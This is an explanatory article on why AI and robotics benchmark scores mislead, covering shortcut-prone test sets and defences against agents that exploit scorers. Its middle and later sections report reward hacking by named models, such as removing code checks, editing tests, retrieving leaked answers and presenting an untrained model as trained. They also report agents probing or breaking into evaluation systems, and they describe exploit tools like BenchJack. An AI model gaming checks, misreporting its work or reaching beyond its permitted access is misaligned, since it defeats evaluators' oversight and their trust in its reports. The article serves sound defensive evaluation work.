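Models with cameras had learned the same shortcut without being designed to. When Li and colleagues gave VAD-Base blank images, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its planned paths barely changed. Its plans became highly unrealistic when they set its speed input to 100 metres per second.

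The metric also hid the problem, because it measured distance from the human's path without checking whether the predicted path stayed on the road. Li and colleagues therefore counted how often predicted paths crossed the road's edge. The network without cameras crossed it in 2.93 percent of cases, compared with 1.59 percent for a version of UniAD that received the car's motion. Yet the network without cameras had the lower average distance, at 0.35 metres against 0.46.

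The network that Zhai and colleagues built had a success rate of zero in closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, according to *iPad* (2025), a study of another driving model. Open-loop tests can also expose the network's weakness if the driving is varied enough. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with a wider range of driving behaviour, the network's open-loop error was 8.36 metres, while three camera-based models had errors of about one metre. This fits the argument in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) that the problem lies in the test data and the metrics, not in open-loop testing itself.

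### Removing the easy scenes

*NAVSIM* (2024), a later benchmark, still uses recorded drives but removes the scenes that need no skill. It drops every scene in which a simple program that keeps the car's speed and direction constant scores above 80 percent. It also drops scenes in which the human driver scored below 80 percent, since these often had faulty labels. This filtering lowered the simple program's average from 79 to 22 percent and raised the human average from 91 to 95 percent.

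The benchmark now takes the command from the map instead of the driver's future path. It also simulates each planned path for four seconds and scores collisions, progress and whether the car stays on the road, so a safe path can score well even if the human driver took another one. For a 2024 contest, the organisers used private recordings and gave entrants only the sensor data.

On the new test, a network given only the car's motion and the command scored 65.6, models with cameras or other sensors scored 83.4 to 84.0, and human drivers scored 94.8. The network without sensors probably did so well because the filter removed only the scenes that one very simple program could handle. Designers could filter again using the stronger network, but the remaining scenes might be too unusual to show much about ordinary driving.

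Models have since caught up with the human score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reported 94.6. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results to examine whether such scores predict closed-loop driving. Across eight models, the rank correlation between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores was 0.90. For the older distance metric, it was −0.36 across seven models, where −1 would be perfect because a lower error is better. Both samples are small, and the second result could easily be due to chance.

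The two benchmarks still disagreed about some models. SafeDrive ranked third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, since slow driving lowers scores more on Bench2Drive. Caution doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the two models that passed it in the Bench2Drive ranking had made even less progress along their routes in NAVSIM. Wang and colleagues also suggest that small errors build up in closed-loop driving, which NAVSIM cannot show because it scores a single four-second plan.

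The second version of NAVSIM tests some of this by adding artificial camera views from positions where the car has shifted or turned, so a model has to plan from situations the human driver never encountered. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the benchmark gives the most weight to the views closest to where the model's first plan would have taken the car, and it multiplies the two stages' scores.

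### A small network that never reads the instruction

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of these problems in robotics. It audits five widely used robot-arm benchmarks with four diagnostics, each designed to isolate a different reason a high score might not reflect general skill. The most popular benchmark, LIBERO, appeared in 79 papers in March 2026 alone.

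The first diagnostic tests whether a policy can get a high score without the abilities people associate with a high score. LIBERO gives the robot an instruction in words, and the top-scoring models are large and extensively trained on robot data. Jiang and colleagues built a network with only 0.09 billion parameters, no such training and no way to read language. LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list, so they could give the network a code for each task instead of the words.

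| LIBERO suite | Small network, best version (%) | Small network, final version (%) | OpenVLA, 7 billion parameters (%) | Best published result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0 | 98.2 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| Object | 100.0 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 98.8 | 94.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| Long | 92.4 | 88.0 | 53.7 | 98.8 |

The small network came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four suites, partly because the researchers saved several versions during training and reported the one that scored best on the test. The final versions came that close on only one suite, though they still scored well above OpenVLA, a widely cited model. LIBERO has no separate set of cases for choosing between versions, so any team can select in this way.

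The same approach worked less well elsewhere. On CALVIN, where a robot attempts chains of five tasks, the network completed an average of 3.24 tasks in the most common version of the test, compared with a record of 4.78. It scored 60 percent on RoboTwin 2.0 without added visual variation, where the record is 96, and 19 percent on RoboCasa, where the record is 79. On SimplerEnv it scored zero. These low scores show that this network found no shortcut, but a different network might find one.

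Jiang and colleagues claim only that a high LIBERO score is weak evidence of general ability, not that high-scoring policies lack it. Someone can pass a written driving test by memorising the answers, but good drivers pass it too. The strength of the evidence depends on how often policies without the ability also score high. Suppose half of all policies can follow instructions, and all of these score high. If 10 percent of the others also score high, there is a 91 percent chance that a high-scoring policy can follow instructions. If 90 percent of the others do, the chance is only 53 percent.

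### Moving the blocks in CALVIN

A policy may have the ability only in the narrow range of situations that the benchmark tests. Experimenters often check for this by changing the scenes or instructions, as LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus do with the LIBERO benchmark. Policies that score high on LIBERO score lower on both variants. But some of the changes go beyond anything in the training data, so the drop may only show that a policy generalises poorly to unfamiliar situations.

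The second diagnostic avoids this by making only changes that the training data already covers. In CALVIN's training data, blocks can start anywhere within a certain range, but the test always puts them in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks within that range, the policy X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 tasks, down from 4.17, and the share of chains in which it completed all five fell from 71 to 46 percent.

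Two older policies, GR-1 and RoboFlamingo, also did worse, losing 0.75 and 0.50 tasks. Jiang and colleagues point out that the newer policies lost more. This could mean that policies are being fitted more closely to the test, but the newer ones also started with higher scores. As a share of the original scores, the three losses were similar, at 25, 23 and 21 percent. The fixed positions may also be easier than average, which would explain some of the loss. Either way, the official score overstates how well these policies handle the range of positions they trained on.

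The researchers then tested whether policies had memorised the exact test cases. They drew new starting positions for LIBERO from the generator that produced the official ones, and the success rates of three policies changed by less than one percentage point. New task sequences in CALVIN changed scores by at most 0.11 tasks. The policies had therefore not memorised individual cases, even though they depended on features that all the cases share.

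Different policies can depend on different features of a task. In a SimplerEnv task where the robot stacks one block on another, Jiang and colleagues started the blocks on top of other blocks instead of on the table. X-VLA's success rate fell from 60 to 31 percent, but the rate of a weaker policy, CogACT, did not fall. When they swapped the colours in the instruction, CogACT's rate fell from 21 to 10 percent, while X-VLA's fell by an amount that could be due to chance. They suspect that the stronger policies act as if every block is on the table, because the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge.

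### Training right beside the test

The third diagnostic concerns the training data. SimplerEnv tests policies in simulation but does not restrict their training data. Teams usually train on recordings of a real robot, in which case a high score suggests that the policy can cope with a large change in conditions. But a team can avoid that change by training on simulated data instead.

To demonstrate this, Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 scripted demonstrations for each of four tasks in the test's own simulator, with objects placed within 2.5 millimetres of the official starting positions and turned by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate policy with 22 million parameters for each task. The policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts (94.8 percent). The reported result for X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and much broader training, was 92 of 96 (95.8 percent).

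The researchers deliberately adjusted the demonstrations until the exploit worked, so the result shows what is possible, not what a typical small policy would score. It also does not suggest that X-VLA did the same. The first diagnostic missed this loophole because the small network that scored zero on SimplerEnv had trained on the usual recordings. Benchmarks could close the loophole by requiring all teams to train on the same data, or reveal its use by requiring them to report how close their data is to the test.

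### Record claims that may be chance

The fourth diagnostic asks whether a new record reflects a better policy or just luck. Most papers publish only an average success rate, which is often not enough to tell. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 LIBERO trials and a new one succeeds in 490 of the same trials. If *b* is the number of trials that only the new policy completes, and *c* the number that only the old one completes, a simple test statistic is roughly

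*Z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

A *Z* above 1.645 is significant at the 5 percent level. With the same published averages, the result can be significant or not, depending on which trials each policy fails. If the new policy completes everything the old one did and five more, *b* is 5 and *c* is 0, so *Z* is 5/√5 = 2.2, which is significant. If the two policies fail on completely different trials, *b* is 15 and *c* is 10, so *Z* is 5/√25 = 1, which is not significant.

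Jiang and colleagues used a more exact version that accounts for differences between tasks. They called a claim provably significant only if every set of results consistent with the published averages would pass.

| Benchmark | Record claims that are provably significant (%) |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7 |
| RoboCasa | 53.3 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7 |

The other 80 percent of LIBERO claims may still be true, but many can't be settled without trial-by-trial results. RoboCasa and RoboTwin also have an advantage here, because fewer teams have published results on them and the gaps between records are larger. Publishing the result of every trial would let anyone run the full test, which can detect much smaller improvements.

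### Comparing fresh, generated, hidden and altered tests

Suppose a public benchmark has 50 table layouts, each with a cup and a plate on the left half of the table, and the instruction is always to pick up the cup. One flawed policy replays a stored movement for each layout. Another looks for the named object only on the left. A third picks up the cup whatever the instruction is.

| Test | Replays stored movements | Looks only on the left | Ignores the instruction |
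|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh layouts from the same generator | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| New generator that puts objects anywhere | Fails | Often fails | Passes |
| Hidden layouts from the original generator | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Public layouts with the cup moved to the right | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Public layouts with an instruction to pick up the plate | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Fresh sampling takes the least work of these methods if the designers still have the generator. It detects memorised cases and scores that were high by luck on one set. But it can make a benchmark look sound when a shortcut works on every case the generator produces. This happened on LIBERO, where scores held up on fresh positions even though a network that could not read had nearly matched the record.

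Procedural generation goes further by having a program create new combinations of objects, layouts and instructions. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, describes a benchmark of 44 tasks generated this way. The program can vary the lighting, the objects, the wording of instructions and the robot's gripper, while the training demonstrations all come from a separate green-screen setting. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9 percent of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3 percent under unfamiliar ones. Such a gap is hard to interpret when many things change at once. A generator varies only what its designers thought of, and if it is public, teams can use it to produce unlimited training data that closely resembles the test.

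Hidden layouts catch the same policies in the table that fresh layouts do, but they stay useful for longer because teams can't train on them. Hiding SimplerEnv's starting positions would have made it much harder to record demonstrations right beside them. However, a hidden test may still resemble the training data too closely. Koran and colleagues note that models tested on Bench2Drive have already trained in its towns, so their scores don't measure how well they would drive somewhere new. Repeated submissions can also gradually reveal a hidden test's contents, and outsiders find the results harder to reproduce.

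Altered tests, often called perturbation suites, are the best way to find out what a policy depends on, provided they change one thing at a time. Each change can only reveal whether the policy depends on the thing changed, so a designer who had only swapped the colours in SimplerEnv's instruction would have concluded that X-VLA was fairly robust. Changes within the training range test whether the score is fair to the task as the policy learned it, but larger changes are better if people take the score as evidence of general skill.

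Designers can look for shortcuts before publishing a benchmark by training a simple model with one important input removed, such as the camera or the instruction. If it scores nearly as well as the best models that receive every input, the test cases probably don't require the missing one. This check takes little compute compared with training a large model, and it would have revealed the problem with nuScenes before teams spent years comparing models on it.

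## Keeping the agent away from the scorer

Good test cases can't protect a score if the system being tested can change it directly. A simulated robot arm has little chance to do this, because its policy can affect the success checker only through the objects the arm moves. But a software agent may be able to read or change the scorer's files with the same commands it uses for its assigned task.

Evaluators can't take those commands away, because an agent has to edit and run software to repair it. NIST's *Background* to its advice on cheating says that running code lets agents solve tasks in many new ways that the evaluators did not intend. Designers can't predict all of these ways, but they can trace the path from the task to the score and look for every point the agent can influence.

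### The path from task to score

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a software library, and it succeeds if the fixed library passes a set of tests.

| Step | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|
| The evaluator copies the library and the instructions into a workspace | Nothing yet, but the agent can later read whatever is there, including any answers left by mistake |
| The agent works on the bug | Every file it has permission to change, and any machine it can reach over the network |
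| The evaluator collects the fixed library | All its contents, including files the task did not ask for |
| A test program runs the library | How the library behaves, and the tests too if they were in the workspace |
| The test program reports which tests passed | The report, if the library's code can interfere with the test program |
| The scorer turns the report into a score | Any text from the agent that reaches the scorer, which matters most if the scorer is a language model |

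When an agent submits a program, the evaluator has to run it to find out whether it works. The agent can therefore influence the result through that program even after it has finished the task.

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating by agents into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer, usually in the first two steps. In grader gaming, it produces something that scores well without doing the task.

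### High scores without solving a task

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how far these weaknesses could raise a score. It built an agent to exploit eight well-known benchmarks without solving any of their tasks. The agent scored 100 percent on six of them, about 98 percent on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73 percent on OSWorld, which tests desktop software use, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

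The following month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also from Berkeley, presented BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to automate such audits. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and where the scorer handles entrants' output. It then searches for flaws, using a list of eight known types and ordinary programs that look for risky patterns in code. Finally, it builds an exploit, runs it and revises it to raise the score on as many tasks as possible. This last stage makes the audit easier to trust, because checking that an exploit earns a high score for no work is easier than confirming a suspected flaw by reading code.

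The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a normal test. The results therefore show what an agent could do without a team rigging the harness.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks that cover software repair, machine learning, command-line work, desktop and web use, and computer networks. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to cover, though BenchJack still succeeded on every task in one part of it. The nine included OSWorld, where the April audit had reached only 73 percent. A low score in an audit may therefore mean only that the auditors have not found the best exploit.

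The auditors built these exploits themselves, so the exploits show that the loopholes existed, not that anyone used them to earn a published score. Wang and colleagues do cite one published score that came partly from leaked answers. IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4 percent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, but it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from records of how people later fixed the same bugs. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61 percent, though it might have solved some of those problems without copying.

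### Eight classes of flaw

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks. The table describes the eight classes of flaw, a general repair for each, and the benchmarks where that class was a main reason the exploit worked.

| Flaw | General repair | Main flaw in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share a machine or a running program | Run the scorer where the agent can't reach it | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
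| The agent can reach the correct answers | Remove them from the workspace and block public copies | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The scorer runs code or commands supplied by the agent | Run submitted code in a separate, restricted environment | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Text in an answer can sway a language model that judges it | Separate the answer from the judge's instructions, and try hostile answers | None |
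| An answer passes because it contains the expected words | Compare complete, specific values | WebArena |
| The scoring logic gives full marks for something easier than the task | Check every condition the task requires | MLE-Bench |
| The scorer trusts a report that the agent could have altered | Produce the result outside the agent's control | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
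| The agent has permissions the task doesn't need | Remove them | None |

The robot checker that never tested whether a bottle had been shaken had a gap in its scoring logic. Most of the other classes of flaw arise only because the agent can act on the evaluation itself. Most individual flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Shared machines were a less common flaw than gaps in scoring logic, but a single instance could expose the whole benchmark, while a logic gap usually had to be exploited task by task.

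Some of the 219 flaws may be harmless alone. Internet access, for instance, doesn't expose the answers until someone posts them online. But two such flaws together can create a loophole.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. Six groups cover isolation, input handling, model judges, scoring robustness, evaluation logic and permissions. Under the seventh, designers attack their own benchmark before releasing it. Because a person has to work through the questions again for each new version of a benchmark, the researchers also automated the process.

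### How far patching helped

After the first audit, Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, using the exploit and the list of flaws. The patches blocked nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched the patched versions for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

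The four were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The researchers attribute these benchmarks' success to features of their original designs, such as strong isolation and scorers that read results in a fixed format. A benchmark that runs the agent and the scorer in the same process needs a redesign, because a patch can block one way of interfering but the agent still has access to everything else in that process.

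The researchers repeated the patching and auditing on these four benchmarks. After three rounds, fewer than 10 percent of the tasks on each benchmark were exploitable, and BenchJack could exploit none on WebArena or OSWorld. This is strong evidence that the patched benchmarks resist the exploits BenchJack can find, but a different auditor might still succeed. The attacker and the defender were both built on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws. The share of exploitable tasks also doesn't measure whether a patched scorer still accepts every honest solution.

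### What agents did without being told to

Evaluators have also searched ordinary test logs for agents that cheated unprompted. In Cybench, one of the benchmarks CAISI examined, an agent has to break into a system or analyse files to find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 solved three tasks, and o3 one, by finding a flag or a worked solution online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the software in two of 498 tasks and saw how someone else had fixed the bug. o4-mini passed five tasks, 1 percent of its attempts, by removing existing checks from the code or adding special handling for the test cases. The rate for this across all five models was 0.2 percent.

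Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in CAISI's Cybench logs guessed at a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, but the edits had no effect because the scoring system restored those files before marking.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has found similar behaviour in longer tasks. Its *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 recorded attempts by 21 models at software and research problems. In 103 of them, a model tried to bypass or ignore the task's constraints without being prompted to. In one, an agent asked to make a training script run faster presented the original model as the newly trained one. In another, the agent wrote its own example answers to train on, which the instructions prohibited. METR found these cases by looking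 for unusual scores and suspicious words, and it warns that their share of the collection is not a reliable estimate of how often such behaviour occurs.

Reported rates of gaming vary widely. Wang and colleagues cite a METR finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed more than 30 percent of evaluation runs. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, cites METR's later estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. CAISI's rates are much lower, partly because they count only successful cheating. Rates also depend on the choice of tasks, since several models found the same loopholes in particular CAISI tasks, so none of these figures is a general rate for a model.

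In 2025, METR also tested whether it helps to tell a model not to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with gaming (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95 |
| Do not cheat | 80 |
| Do not reward hack | 70 |
| The result will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70 |

The differences may be due to chance. With 20 attempts per prompt, for example, a fall from 80 to 70 percent would be a change of only two attempts. Still, no wording came close to ending the behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with instructions that named the specific exploit, which suggests that general appeals are too vague. But an evaluator can name an exploit only after discovering it, so such instructions can't replace technical protection.

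Clear rules are useful even if agents sometimes break them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes an earlier prompt that banned looking up any information about a software vulnerability. The evaluators thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable, since human researchers often do it. The new prompt allows the download but prohibits looking up detailed analyses or attack code. It also includes a warning that an agent will fail if it crashes the server without using the specified vulnerability. The improved rules reduced false alarms when CAISI searched the logs for cheating.

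Models differ in how readily they game a test. The research group Palisade tested agents that had to beat a strong chess program but could also tamper with the game. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* adapted this test and added three other scenarios. Across all four, o3 gamed by far the most, often even when told not to, followed by o1-preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also judged the results, using a single prompt, which is a reason for some caution about its own low rate. According to the paper, this ranking is consistent with what Palisade and METR had found.

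AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them. NIST, by contrast, cites a study of deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more.

AISI's most serious case also involved an impossible task, though AISI had made it impossible by accident. The model set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief Independent Investigation* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to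 steal the answers.

### Why one defence is not enough

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested two defences separately and together. Their agents had to improve a machine-learning program that judged credit risk, classified images or detected sentiment in text. An agent could cheat by changing the code that calculated the score, or by using the test data during training. One defence calculated the score with a clean copy of the scoring code, stored outside the agent's workspace. The other blocked access to the test data during training.

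The researchers first ran scripted attacks 120 times under each arrangement with each of two language models. With no defence, both kinds of cheating succeeded every time. The clean copy only stopped changes to the scorer from affecting the result, and blocking the test data only stopped cheating that used that data. Only the two defences together stopped both kinds of cheating.

The researchers then ran two types of agent with an ordinary instruction to improve the score. The agents changed the scoring code in exactly half of the attempts and never touched the test data. That rate could mean that one type of agent always changed the code and the other never did, so it is a weak guide to agents in general. Both models were also small, and the researchers did not test whether an agent could break out of the workspace.

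Scoring from a clean copy increased the typical running time of these agents by 25 to 31 percent. When the agent changed nothing, both defences together added only about 2 percent. Most of the added time therefore came from the extra rounds of scoring that active agents triggered.

### Separate machines and hidden answers

The most important defence is to run the scorer on a machine the agent can't reach and send it only the finished work. For example, in some cybersecurity tasks that CAISI logged, agents received a copy of the software running on the server they had to attack. Some models edited their copy, apparently to weaken the server's protections, but this never helped because the server was on another machine.

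Separating the agent from the scorer makes it harder for the agent to test its work. Software engineers run tests repeatedly and learn from the failures, and an agent that can't see the official tests loses some of this feedback. Evaluators can provide separate practice tests instead. Separation is also harder to arrange when the task is to set up a whole computer, because the result is the state of the machine. The evaluator has to copy that machine or inspect it from outside, which takes more time and storage.

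Designers also have to keep the answers out of the agent's reach. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. Leaks can affect a large share of a score. According to Rogero, the coding-tool company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the model judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. That figure depends on the reviewing model's accuracy.

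Removing a project's entire history would prevent some leaks, but developers often use that history to find out why code was written as it was. Benchmark designers can keep it available for this purpose by deleting only the changes made after the bug was reported. CAISI also suggests hidden tests that check different values from those the agent can see, which would catch an agent that had written the visible answers into its code. If these tests require anything the instructions leave out, they will fail honest solutions.

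### Scoring from a clean copy

Even if agents can edit the tests in their workspace, the evaluator can score their work with an untouched copy. This is why the edits to test files in CAISI's logs had no effect. But Wang and colleagues found that SWE-bench restored only the known test files and kept other files the agent had added, some of which could affect how the tests ran. A safer method is to start with a complete clean copy of the project and transfer only the changes the task calls for.

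This restricts some good engineering. A developer who fixes a bug might also correct a faulty test, add a new one or change the build settings. If the evaluator discards such changes, the benchmark can't credit them, and a fix that depends on them may fail. Designers can avoid this by telling the agent which files will count, or by having someone review changes to the others.

### Limiting the network

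Blocking the internet stops an agent from looking up answers, but also from consulting manuals and installing software. CAISI found that installing packages was the most common use of the internet in its evaluations. Agents in cybersecurity tasks also used it to read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers. CAISI therefore decided to let cybersecurity agents install packages and visit sites on an approved list, but to run its coding tests fully offline.

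The stricter rule for coding makes sense because installing a package can reveal the answer. In CAISI's logs, o3 sometimes installed the latest version of a library and read the code that fixed the bug. Evaluators could install the necessary packages in advance, but then an agent couldn't choose a different one.

The effect of blocking a site can be hard to interpret. NIST reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks it was using, performance fell by about 15 percent. Some of that drop may have occurred because the models could no longer do honest research. Agents may also look for ways around a block. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain uses of GitHub, a site where developers share code.

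Some tests need internet access. BrowseComp, for example, measures how well an agent finds information online, so disconnecting the agent would make the task impossible. Rogero cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answer key in 18 runs, succeeding in two. A designer can block known copies of the answers, but new copies may appear elsewhere.

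### Treating output as data

The scorer should read the agent's output as data in a fixed format and never follow instructions or run commands it contains. If the output is a program, the evaluator should run it in a restricted environment and measure the results from outside that environment. A language model used as a judge needs similar protection, because an answer can include text addressed to the judge.

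A scorer that requires a strict format can mark a correct answer wrong, without anyone noticing, because the agent wrote a number in words or added an explanation. Evaluators can reduce this risk by describing the format clearly and letting the agent check its answer against it before submitting. Limiting what a judge reads is harder when the explanation is part of the task. Removing the explanation would keep the agent from using it to sway the judge, but the judge could then no longer tell whether the agent had reasoned well.

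None of these defences stops an agent from gaming the task through the work it submits. Neither o4-mini, which removed checks from the code, nor the agents that crashed a server needed to touch the scorer. In both cases it worked as written but accepted the wrong result. The server crashes happened on the CVE-Bench benchmark, and CAISI is adopting a new version whose developers have strengthened the servers against unintended attacks.

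## Setting the rules for teams that submit

Running the scorer on a separate machine stops an agent from changing its own score. But the people who enter the agent still decide what to train it on, how often to submit it and which result to publish. Organisers need rules to limit these choices, because a score usually measures only part of what they want, and a prize for that part changes how teams spend their time.

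### How a prize shifts effort

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect what the tests don't cover. This happens when spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on another.

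Suppose a robotics team spends *t* hours a week tuning its robot for the rooms in a public test and *u* hours making it work in unfamiliar rooms. It chooses the hours that maximise

6*t* + 6*u* + *bt* − (½*t*² + ½*u*² + ½*tu*).

The team cares about its robot, so each hour of work is worth 6 to the team even without a prize. The prize adds *b* for each hour of tuning, because only tuning raises the score. The part in brackets is the burden of the work, and its last term makes an hour on one task more burdensome the more hours the team spends on the other. The team's best choice satisfies *t* + ½*u* = 6 + *b* and *u* + ½*t* = 6. Suppose also that the organisers value an hour of tuning at 1 and an hour on unfamiliar rooms at 3.

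| Prize per hour of tuning | Hours of tuning | Hours on unfamiliar rooms | Value to the organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With the largest prize, the team works 50 percent longer and does three times as much tuning, but the organisers get a quarter less of what they want. The prize would help if the organisers valued the other work less than twice as much as tuning, because each extra hour of tuning displaces half an hour of that work.

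Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important task may do best to pay little or nothing extra for the measured ones. The employer can also restrict what the worker may do. Much of the reward for a high score in a contest is publicity that the organisers don't control, so often they can only forbid some ways of getting the score.

### Choices the rules leave to the team

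Training data is one such choice. SimplerEnv left it open, which allowed Jiang and colleagues to train on data close to the test cases. Even a ban on training with the test itself still allows training on imitations of it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a company can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. The foundation suspects that this has happened with its first two benchmarks, deliberately or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmarks' number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code. The model had therefore probably seen ARC puzzles in training, but this doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained it for the test.

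Rules also have to specify how many attempts a team gets and which one counts. If the best attempt counts, each new attempt gives a team another chance at a lucky high score. Under the Thompson Challenge's *Results Submission* rules, teams may submit once a day, failed submissions count toward that limit, and the last run is the official result. This prevents a team from falling back on an earlier high score, but it can still stop submitting as soon as it gets a lucky one.

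Human help is harder to define because people design every entry. To demonstrate an extreme case, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on all the public games in its third benchmark by replaying human moves. Less extreme help can also raise a score without adding general ability. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness that researchers had built with a few of the public games in mind. On another game, it scored 0.0 percent with or without that harness.

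The foundation therefore allowed no special harnesses on its official leaderboard and set up a separate community leaderboard for entries that used them. This rule lasted only a few months.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover each game's goal by acting. Each level is scored by

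*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is roughly the median number among people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as people do gets 25 percent for the level. Thinking doesn't count as an action.

The limit of 1.15 on the ratio reduces the reward for loopholes. If a model found a trick that finished a 20-action level in two actions, the ratio would be 10. Because the formula squares the ratio, that level would count as much as 100 levels played at human efficiency if there were no limit. The paper gives the maximum for a level as 115 percent, but its formula would allow 132 percent because it applies the limit before squaring.

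Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game, and a model's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent. One that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25 percent. The score therefore measures efficiency more than completion, and a reader can't tell from a low score how many games a model finished.

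When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's new model on the 55 games of the semi-private test under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's maker, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long conversation instead of dropping parts of it.

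| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI had already suggested an explanation in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers examined the games of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because its low scores puzzled them. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and produced a sixth as much text.

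Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness with no private reasoning as with a little, which fits this explanation. A model that can't reason privately may write more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test this idea, and each score comes from a single run.

OpenAI concludes that evaluators should use the settings its customers use, because a test always measures a model together with its harness. ARC Prize holds that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it. Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize may report both results, with the harness clearly labelled.

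OpenAI's position is persuasive as a description of what Astra can do. Neither setting contains any knowledge of the games, unlike the harness that raised Claude's score to 97.1 percent. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they had just been thinking. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same software.

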